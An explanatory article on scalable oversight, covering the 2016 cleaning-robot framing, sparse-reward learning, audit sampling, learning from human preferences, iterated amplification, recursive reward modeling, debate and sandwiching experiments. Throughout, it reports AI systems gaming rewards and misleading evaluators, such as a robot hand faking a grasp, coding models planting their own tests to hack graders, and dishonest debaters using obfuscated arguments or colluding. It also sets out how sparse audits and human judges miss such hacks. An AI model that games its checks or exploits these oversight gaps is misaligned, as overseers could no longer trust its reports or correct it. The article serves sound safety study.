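# Scalable oversight: training AI on tasks that people can rarely afford to evaluate

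## What problem did the 2016 paper pose, and how has its meaning changed?

Scalable oversight is the AI safety problem of how people can supervise the training of an AI system when evaluating its work properly takes too much time or money to do often. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which presented it as one of five practical problems that machine learning researchers could start experimenting on immediately. Since then, many researchers have also used the term for a harder situation, in which people could not judge the work reliably even with unlimited time and money.

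The problem is most acute in reinforcement learning, where an AI system, called an agent, tries actions and receives a number, called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent towards the actions that earned more reward. The algorithm has access only to the reward, not to what the designer intended, so what the agent learns depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

Amodei and colleagues use a fictional office-cleaning robot as their example. Its designer cares about something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training attempt, so the designer uses a proxy, a signal that is easier to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A camera can easily check for visible dirt after every attempt, but a robot whose reward depends on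 visible dirt gets just as much reward for pushing a mess under the rug as for cleaning it up.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Often a proxy tracks the real goal well until a system is trained to maximize it. A cleaning robot's success may correlate with how much bleach it uses, but if the designer rewards bleach use, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law.

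Reward hacking and harmful side effects, such as knocking over a vase while crossing a room, are separate entries on the 2016 list. In both cases the designer has written down the wrong objective. Two more entries concern the learning process. An agent may do damage while exploring, for example by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or may fail in surroundings unlike those it trained in. Scalable oversight differs from all four because the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, but can't practically do so often. In an interview that summer, Dario Amodei gave the example of a robot that asks everybody in the building about every object it finds before throwing anything away (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). The robot would always do the right thing, but nobody would buy it. The problem is whether it could instead ask a couple of times and work out the rest.

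### Learning from rare rewards

Amodei and colleagues formalize the question as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Training consists of episodes, each a complete attempt at the task. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of the episodes, or of the steps within them, but its score counts the reward from every episode. They acknowledge in a footnote that their discussion draws heavily on an earlier informal essay by one of them, Paul Christiano.

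In the random setting, a random subset of episodes comes with a reward. In the active setting, the agent can request the reward for the episodes where seeing it would teach the agent the most, and the aim is to keep both requests and training time low. An obvious baseline in both settings is to ignore the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, but this generally learns very slowly. The challenge is to use the unlabelled episodes to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had come with a reward.

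Much of the problem is finding proxies for detailed evaluation and learning when they are reliable. The robot might discover that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed evaluation, and later that visible dirt predicts the person's answer. It could then learn a good cleaning policy from very few detailed evaluations.

Amodei and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion from this that an agent can do better by keeping its work visible. Suppose the agent is aiming for a good result on the rare, reliable evaluation, and uses people's frequent everyday reactions to predict that result. If it hides a mess under the rug, the user smiles, but the smile no longer predicts anything. This argument holds only if the rare evaluation is reliable and the agent treats everyday reactions as evidence about the reward. If the training algorithm simply rewards good reactions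 whenever a real evaluation is missing, the agent benefits from hiding the mess.

How might an agent learn from episodes that carry no reward? Amodei and colleagues list four approaches:

- Supervised reward learning trains a model to predict the reward, and uses its predictions on the unlabelled episodes, with less weight where the model is unsure.
- Semi-supervised or active reward learning speeds up the training of that predictor, for instance by picking out striking events and asking for the reward there.
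- Unsupervised value iteration uses the unlabelled episodes to learn which situations lead to which, and so improves the agent's estimates of how much reward lies ahead.
- Unsupervised model learning uses the same observations to improve a model of the environment with which the agent plans.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also mentions two approaches outside this framework. In distant supervision, people provide statistics about the system's decisions in aggregate, or rough rules that produce many noisy labels, instead of evaluating individual decisions. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent makes a few abstract decisions and delegates the details to sub-agents, which it trains with synthetic rewards. The top-level agent can then learn from very sparse feedback, while the sub-agents get plenty. According to a footnote, the sub-agents may fail to serve the top-level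 agent's goals, so that agent faces the same problem with them that the designer faces with it.

The first experiment proposed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was very modest. An agent would learn a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, while seeing the reward on only a random 10% of episodes. The test was whether it would learn nearly as fast as it would with the reward on every episode. The paper described success as quite likely and suggested trying Atari games next.

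Researchers now run much the same test on language models. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemReward*, gave models the true reward on 20% of their attempts at mathematics, question-answering and coding problems. Their larger model averaged 75.7% when training ignored the other attempts, 77.0% when those attempts had predicted rewards, and 79.1% when every attempt had its true reward. For a smaller model, the figures were 62.7%, 68.1% and 70.5%. The gain depended on the predictor. A more conventional one, a language model fine-tuned to classify answers as right or wrong, gave the larger model no real improvement over ignoring the unlabelled attempts.

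Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, found something similar on mathematics problems. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems to 1,000 labelled ones, with the model's own confidence as the reward, improved accuracy by only 0.6 points. The gain rose to 3.2 points when they used only the unlabelled problems on which the model's progress resembled its progress on the labelled ones. In both studies, the researchers created the scarcity by withholding true answers that already existed. This makes the experiments clean, but the problems are easier than inspecting an office.

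### What a hundred inspections can catch

Suppose the cleaning robot trains for 10,000 episodes and a thorough inspection takes three hours. Inspecting every episode would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work for one person. The designer has 300 hours, enough to inspect 100 randomly chosen episodes, or 1% of the total.

If the robot hides messes in 2% of episodes, there is a 98% chance that it hid nothing in any given episode the designer inspects. The chance that it hid nothing in all 100 is 0.98^100, about 13%, so inspecting these 100 episodes, one in every hundred, gives the designer an 87% chance of catching the robot at least once. But if the robot hides messes in 0.1% of episodes, the chance of catching it falls to 1 − 0.999^100, about 10%. Raising that to 95% would take about 3,000 inspections, or 9,000 hours.

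Catching the robot once is also far from enough to train the habit out of it. At a rate of 2%, the robot hides messes in 200 episodes. The inspectors will find about two of them, and the other 198 will still earn full reward.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested this sort of arithmetic in real training. Their language model wrote programs, and it could hack the weaker of two checks by supplying its own test function, which the grader then ran. The stronger check used the problem's real tests. About a quarter of the model's attempts were hacks at the start, and the researchers could audit only a third of the answers that passed the weaker check. When they picked those answers at random, hacks made up 46–56% of attempts by the end, about the same as with no audits (53%).

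Better targeting brought hacking close to zero with about half as many audits. The training algorithm rewards each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, so it reinforces a hack most strongly when most of the other answers fail. Li and colleagues therefore audited the problems with the fewest passing answers first. They also had to penalize a hack more heavily than an honest failure, because targeted audits did no better than random ones when a caught hack was scored as an ordinary failure. This is decent evidence for the 2016 hunch that choosing what to check is the interesting case, although the experiments covered only two coding environments and fairly small models.

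All of these numbers depend on the assumption that the strong check is reliable, which Li and colleagues state among their limitations. In the office, this means that an inspector who opens the right closet recognises what is in it. If inspectors recognise only one hidden mess in ten, the effective rate drops from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of catching anything in 100 inspections drops from 87% to 18%. If they never recognise a hidden mess, the chance is zero, even if the designer inspects all 10,000 episodes.

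The records would also look excellent. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that rising reward can conceal falling performance whenever the information available in training cannot separate correct answers from errors that the checker accepts. The same caution applies to developers' published figures. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, states that confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. That is reassuring about the hacks the auditors could confirm, but any number of others could have gone unconfirmed.

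This worry is much easier to take seriously when the work is a long program with one subtle flaw and the inspector is a worse programmer than its author. In an office, by contrast, a determined inspector will eventually look under the rug, so the worry is hard to take seriously.

### Learning the reward from people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was the first large success on the cost problem, and it also gave a small example of the recognition problem. It took the first approach on the 2016 paper's list by training a reward model, which predicts how people would score an agent's behaviour.

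Their method runs three processes at the same time. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward. A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which looks better. Training continually adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the comparisons collected so far. If the model assigns total rewards of A and B to two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)). This probability is 50% when the totals are equal and about 73% when the first clip's total is one point higher.

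People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The agents learned a good deal on most games, but the one trained on Q*bert never got past the first level. The method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Labelling for an Atari game cost an estimated $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for computing, so reducing the labelling further would have saved little money.

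Two results from Christiano and colleagues bear on the hopes of 2016. They asked for feedback on the clips where several reward models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random. They also tried collecting all the feedback at the start of training. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same rally forever. The reward model had learned from the clumsy play of an untrained agent and stopped being a good guide once the agent improved, so learning when the proxy held required checking it repeatedly.

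In the other failure, evaluators misjudged behaviour they could see directly, so more comparisons would not have fixed it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

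But they could do this only because they knew what the evaluators were missing. The 2017 method reduces the number of human judgments needed but does not check their quality. It has no equivalent of the few hours of detailed inspection that the 2016 scheme was supposed to rely on.

### Two definitions

By 2022 the recognition problem had become part of the definition of scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define the term as supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. They want supervision that keeps working when models know things that people do not or actively mislead people.

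The 2022 paper cites the 2016 paper in support of its definition, and Amodei is an author of both. But the 2016 section on scalable oversight doesn't discuss systems that outperform their supervisors, and the paper's introduction argues that accidents can be discussed productively without bringing in superintelligence. The 2016 definition assumes a true evaluation that someone could carry out given enough time. Under the 2022 definition, such an evaluation may not exist, which would leave semi-supervised reinforcement learning with nothing to learn from. Sampling and reward prediction help a system learn from a limited number of good judgments. When there are none, researchers have to improve the judge, so work under the later definition turns to methods such as splitting a task among helpers or having AI systems debate in front of a person.

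Both meanings are in current use. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, credits the scalable oversight literature with the idea that supervision is a costly resource with a budget. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, combines both meanings, saying that supervision is hard to scale when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. Some papers carefully distinguish the two. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) draws on methods originally developed to make labelling cheaper, but stresses that it uses them for cases where no single expert could verify the whole answer.

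The 2016 problem remains a serious one. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the two definitions and argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Engineers who could understand any page of that code may still have time to read only a small part of it.

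## How could people judge work that they cannot check unaided?

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for supervising AI systems on work that a person cannot evaluate alone. In each, the person gets help from other AI systems, often copies of the one being trained. The worry is that nobody can check this help either, and much of the later research examines when that worry is justified.

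### Splitting the question

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Suppose a person has to judge which of two transit system designs is better for a city. They can't easily tell, and it would take ten years to see how a finished system performs. But they can break the question into smaller ones, such as which design costs less and which groups of passengers each would serve badly. Copies of the model answer these, and the person combines the answers. A single copy is then trained to give the combined answer directly.

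Four processes run at the same time:

1. A person takes a question, puts several subquestions to the model, and writes an answer after seeing its replies.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part in this, which is choosing subquestions and combining the replies.
3. The imitator works with copies of the first model to answer many more questions than the person has time for.
4. The first model learns to predict those answers from the questions alone.

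At first the model's replies are random, so the person can answer only easy questions. The model learns to copy those answers, which lets the person answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Because there is no answer key, the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines replies. The method therefore works only if a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone, though a 10% improvement would be enough to learn from.

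Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic problems. In one, the model received a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after up to 63 shuffles. One can find where 40 shuffles take an item by asking where the first 20 take it, and then where 20 more take it from there. On all five problems, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of examples, while amplification required only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question.

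But a short program split up the tasks in place of a person. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. The experiments do show that a model can learn from a target that its own copies help to produce, without the process collapsing into nonsense, which wasn't obvious in advance.

### Splitting the evaluation

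*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modeling, in which AI helps people score work rather than produce answers for a model to imitate. The method starts by training an agent with an ordinary reward model on a task that people can evaluate unaided. That agent then helps people judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on.

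One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a novel after every training attempt would take far too long, so AI assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. The user uses this information to score the novel. Most educated people could do the assistants' jobs, so people can train the assistants with ordinary feedback.

The final agent could in principle write better than the user and all the assistants, because the user and assistants only have to recognize a good novel. This works only if evaluating work is easier than doing it, which Leike and colleagues state as an assumption. They note that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may mean working it out from scratch, and suggest asking for an explanation as well. The assistants also have to cover everything that matters. For example, if none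 checks for plagiarism, the agent may learn to plagiarize. Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes would accumulate, with an assistant's small mistakes leading to a worse agent at the next step.

### A trial on whole books

OpenAI tried both ideas on a task that is easy to split into parts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to summarize entire novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, but the training books averaged over 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book.

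People wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. They judged each summary only against the text the model had just condensed, so they didn't have to read the book. Having people read each book first would have cost over fifty times as much per judgment.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the others on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but on average the model's were much worse than the human ones.

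The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person judging the next summary up sees only the summaries below it, so they cannot notice the mistake. Splitting the book can also make the final summary miss resentment that builds slowly, if each sign of it is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

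Summaries of whole books scored well below summaries at any single level, because they accumulated the mistakes from every level beneath them. More training on the upper levels might have fixed this, but the last model Wu and colleagues trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before.

### Two advisers who disagree

The third proposal, debate, relies on an opponent to find mistakes. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and reinforcement learning trains both agents, typically two copies of one model, to win it. After training, a user can ask for an answer and skip the debate.

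Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a user should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have picked Alaska because of a problem Bob could solve. The debate therefore continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

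Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A simple game shows why this might be true. Eight cards lie face down, and the judge has time to turn over only one. The cards show the numbers 1 to 8 in order, so they sum to 36, but a dishonest debater says 40. That debater must then give a sum for each half of the cards, and the judge checks that the two sums add up to 40. The opponent, which knows the cards, chooses which half to challenge.

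| Split | Disputed claim | Dishonest debater's halves | True halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cards 1 to 8 sum to 40 | 10 and 30 | 10 and 26 |
| 2 | Cards 5 to 8 sum to 30 | 11 and 19 | 11 and 15 |
| 3 | Cards 7 and 8 sum to 19 | 7 and 12 | 7 and 8 |

The judge turns over the last card, which the dishonest debater claimed was a 12, and sees an 8. The debater could have spread the extra 4 differently, but at least one half's total would still be false at every split, so the opponent can always trace the error to a single card. A debater who says 36 can give true totals at every split, and the last card will match the claim. With a million cards, the debate would need twenty splits, and the judge would still turn over only one card.

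Irving and colleagues make the general point with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a judge can quickly check a proof of "yes". Here, "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once may take a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. A lone adviser can help with such problems by supplying the proof, which in this case is the route.

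With two debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One such problem is working out who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly. A full explanation would have to cover every possible reply to every move, but two perfect players can show the judge the answer by playing a single game, and the judge only needs to know the rules.

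This proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. They also said they were unsure whether people are good enough judges. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, and a debate about a proof thousands of pages long may end on a step full of words the judge doesn't know.

In the main experiment of "AI safety via debate", two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed. Both could see the image, but the judge, a small neural network, could not. One debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels instead of arguing in words. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits better fitted the pixels it had seen. An image counted as a success only if the honest debater won against all nine possible false claims.

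The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen in a debate. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the dishonest debater had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. When it could win with any wrong digit, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

These are big improvements, but the game favors honest debaters. A debater could reveal misleading pixels but couldn't invent them, as it could invent evidence in a debate in ordinary language. The debaters also planned each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with direct access to the judge, which nobody can do with a human judge.

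### Flaws that neither side can find

In the card game, the opponent always knows which half is false because it can add. Debate can fail when the opponent knows that a claim is false but can't find the mistake.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. They had found rules to deal with several dishonest tactics, including evasiveness and ambiguous wording. But they had no solution to what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can find.

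They use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose the question is whether an enormous number has any factors besides 1 and itself. Quick tests can show that such factors exist without finding them, so the honest debater runs one and says yes. The dishonest debater says no, and splits this answer into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But it can't reliably tell which one to challenge at each split unless it can find the factors, which may take more computing than either debater has.

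The dishonest debater can make the same complaint, that there must be a mistake somewhere in the proof that the test works. The judge now has two complicated arguments, and each debater insists that the other's is wrong somewhere. Every step in the honest argument is true, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one, so checking a few steps at random will probably miss the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a proof, but they saw no similar clue in the physics debates. They also describe a simple way to build an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues for that subclaim, and then repeats the process. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has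 collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough for a debater to search completely or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes. They thought many important decisions depend on arguments that meet neither condition, and that this problem might also limit iterated amplification.

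### Short arguments and robust ones

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with arguments that a debater can search completely. In the simplest version, one debater writes out its whole argument, the other points to a single step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the honest debater can win with little more computing than it takes to work through the problem once, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

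One version of debate also allows for judges who disagree with each other. Suppose a debater is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and predicts that 75% of people would say a certain study has a clear flaw. If its opponent objects, a panel of people judges the study, and the debater wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. This version saves human effort only if small errors in such percentages don't add up to a different conclusion. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of the argument's sensitivity to these errors.

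Flaws can't stay hidden here because the opponent can check every step. But this assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgments, that those judgments are right, and that someone can write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the first two among their open problems. The third may be the hardest to meet. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, considers a model that solves a problem quickly using shortcuts it learned in training, when a solution that people can follow would be impossibly long. Expanding only the disputed steps, as in the card game, would avoid writing out the whole argument, but it makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

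*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to splitting but changed who has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimates. If the prover named the right direction, it gains in proportion to the estimator's error. Otherwise, it loses in proportion to that error.

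Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither it nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gains nothing, and saying "too high" works no better, so the prover can't gain from a flaw that it can't find.

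They proved that an estimator can limit any dishonest prover to roughly this result on average, using computation comparable to the prover's. They also proved that an honest prover can beat any estimator if it can answer every subquestion that comes up and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ (rho) if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing when each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, so a low ρ means a robust argument. The original theorem defined stability incorrectly, and this definition comes from the corrected version of July 2026.

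Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. The chance that the conclusion changes is therefore at most four times the chance that a given favourable study is wrong, so ρ is 4. If a debater in the card game had to name all eight cards at once, one wrong card would make the total wrong, so ρ would be 8.

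The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the splitting. With ρ at 4 and a depth of 5, that is 1/4,096, though the last round alone can be worth almost 1. The bound on the estimator's compute includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. These are worst-case guarantees, and training may go better in practice.

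If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the method rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reasonably describe this as erring on the side of safety. But it means the two replies cover much the same two kinds of argument that Barnes and Christiano already thought people could trust. Long arguments in which every step has to be right remain a problem, and arguments that a large program has no security holes often take this form.

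### When debaters have to learn what the judge accepts

These theorems describe what good debaters could achieve, but barely address how debaters become good. In training, debaters have to learn what convinces the judge from one verdict at a time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem mathematically. In each round, one debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer, and success is measured by how few wrong answers they propose.

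In one case, opposed debaters can propose the wrong answer in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters do so at most once. Most questions in this case have an easy answer, but each needs its own winning argument, which the debaters can only guess. The proposing debater can guarantee only that it loses no more than half the rounds, and it can do that while giving wrong answers. Cooperating debaters don't need to win, so they can use the verdicts purely to learn the right answers.

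Lechner and colleagues suggest that training debaters to cooperate may be a promising direction. It is hard to see how developers could use this suggestion, because the theorem assumes that the cooperating debaters aim for the right answer. Developers who could build such agents would have much less need for oversight. In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but warned that the two could collude on a consistent set of lies.

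The result about unreliable judges is more worrying. When a system learns from ordinary labelled examples, a small share of wrong labels need not cause a much larger share of mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that debate can be far more fragile. If the best possible debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, then for some problems k wrong verdicts force even cooperating debaters to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. If d is 20, ten wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 200 mistakes.

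This is a worst case, but human judges will make errors. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the honest side could often win only if the judge was at least 99% confident about a single step, which they thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

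## Do these methods help judges, and do they still work in training?

To test an oversight method, researchers need to know which of its verdicts were right, but the methods are meant for work that nobody can check. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model can do better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end.

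One of Cotra's examples was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one doctor has read, but also on a great deal of debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only the good advice out of it. If they find a method that works while doctors can still check the results, there is some reason to trust that method later, when nobody can check them.

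### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, with known answers in place of expert judgment. MMLU's questions come largely from practice exams for students and professionals. QuALITY's questions are about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story. Participants could question a language model however they liked.

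| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. But these results come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues excluded one unusually strong performer from each group. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which a real overseer never would. They became overconfident too, and on exam questions where their combined vote implied 99% confidence, the answer was right 81% of the time.

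In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants sent fewer messages in conversations that led to a right answer (4.5 on average) than in those that led to a wrong one (5.6), and they did best when they sent none. Harder questions probably take more messages, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But it is consistent with participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

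A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could explain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 57%, as participants did alone. If that person instead uses a model's answers for the questions they don't know, and the model gets 57% of those right, the score rises to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, almost exactly what participants scored with the model. The match is partly luck, because people and models tend to find the same questions hard, so this strategy alone would probably have scored a little lower. On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, well below the actual 76.8%, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on those questions.

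How people got their scores matters because deferring to the model stops being oversight as models improve. If a model is right on 95% of the questions that its users can't answer, users who defer to it will also be right on 95% of them, but they will accept all of its mistakes, including any deliberate ones.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people answered questions after chatting with the language model GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people using it were right only 69%. Those who also read a short argument for each option reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

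In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check. This group got 73% right, and the others got 74%. Always accepting GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%, so about 16 hours of research per person did not improve accuracy.

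The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, although less so than in its right ones. Many participants took a failure to find contrary evidence as support for an answer. One explained that "more often than not, AI is correct". Experts thought that only 39% of the research questions for problems GPT-4 got wrong would point a non-expert towards the right answer. Both kinds of help were very simple, so we can infer little from these results about how well a full debate would work.

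The experiments do show how much the choice of comparison matters. Most debate experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for training on human feedback. Researchers usually assign the consultant the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, so a judge who believes everything scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, so a judge who believes everything is right as often as the consultant. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which a method had beaten open consultancy.

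### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Up to 2024, debate worked best when the debaters could see something the judge could not. In experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge, and judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the story, which suggests that debate helped partly by finding the right passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on problems with no hidden text, including mathematics and coding, and got mixed results. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first gains in judge accuracy from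 training the debaters, again on questions about stories.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract logic puzzles, without hiding any information from the judge. A stronger model solved each problem, then acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed with the solution and why. After two further rounds of argument, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the stronger model defended its solution without a critic.

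Each judge's score is its macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. If 61% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.38. The table shows how much higher the judge scored with debate than with consultancy, in hundredths of a point.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
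| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences are not statistically significant, and the third gain fell to 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. This is useful in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

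In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage and made the judge check less. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one. The two differences between the successful and unsuccessful pairs occurred together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

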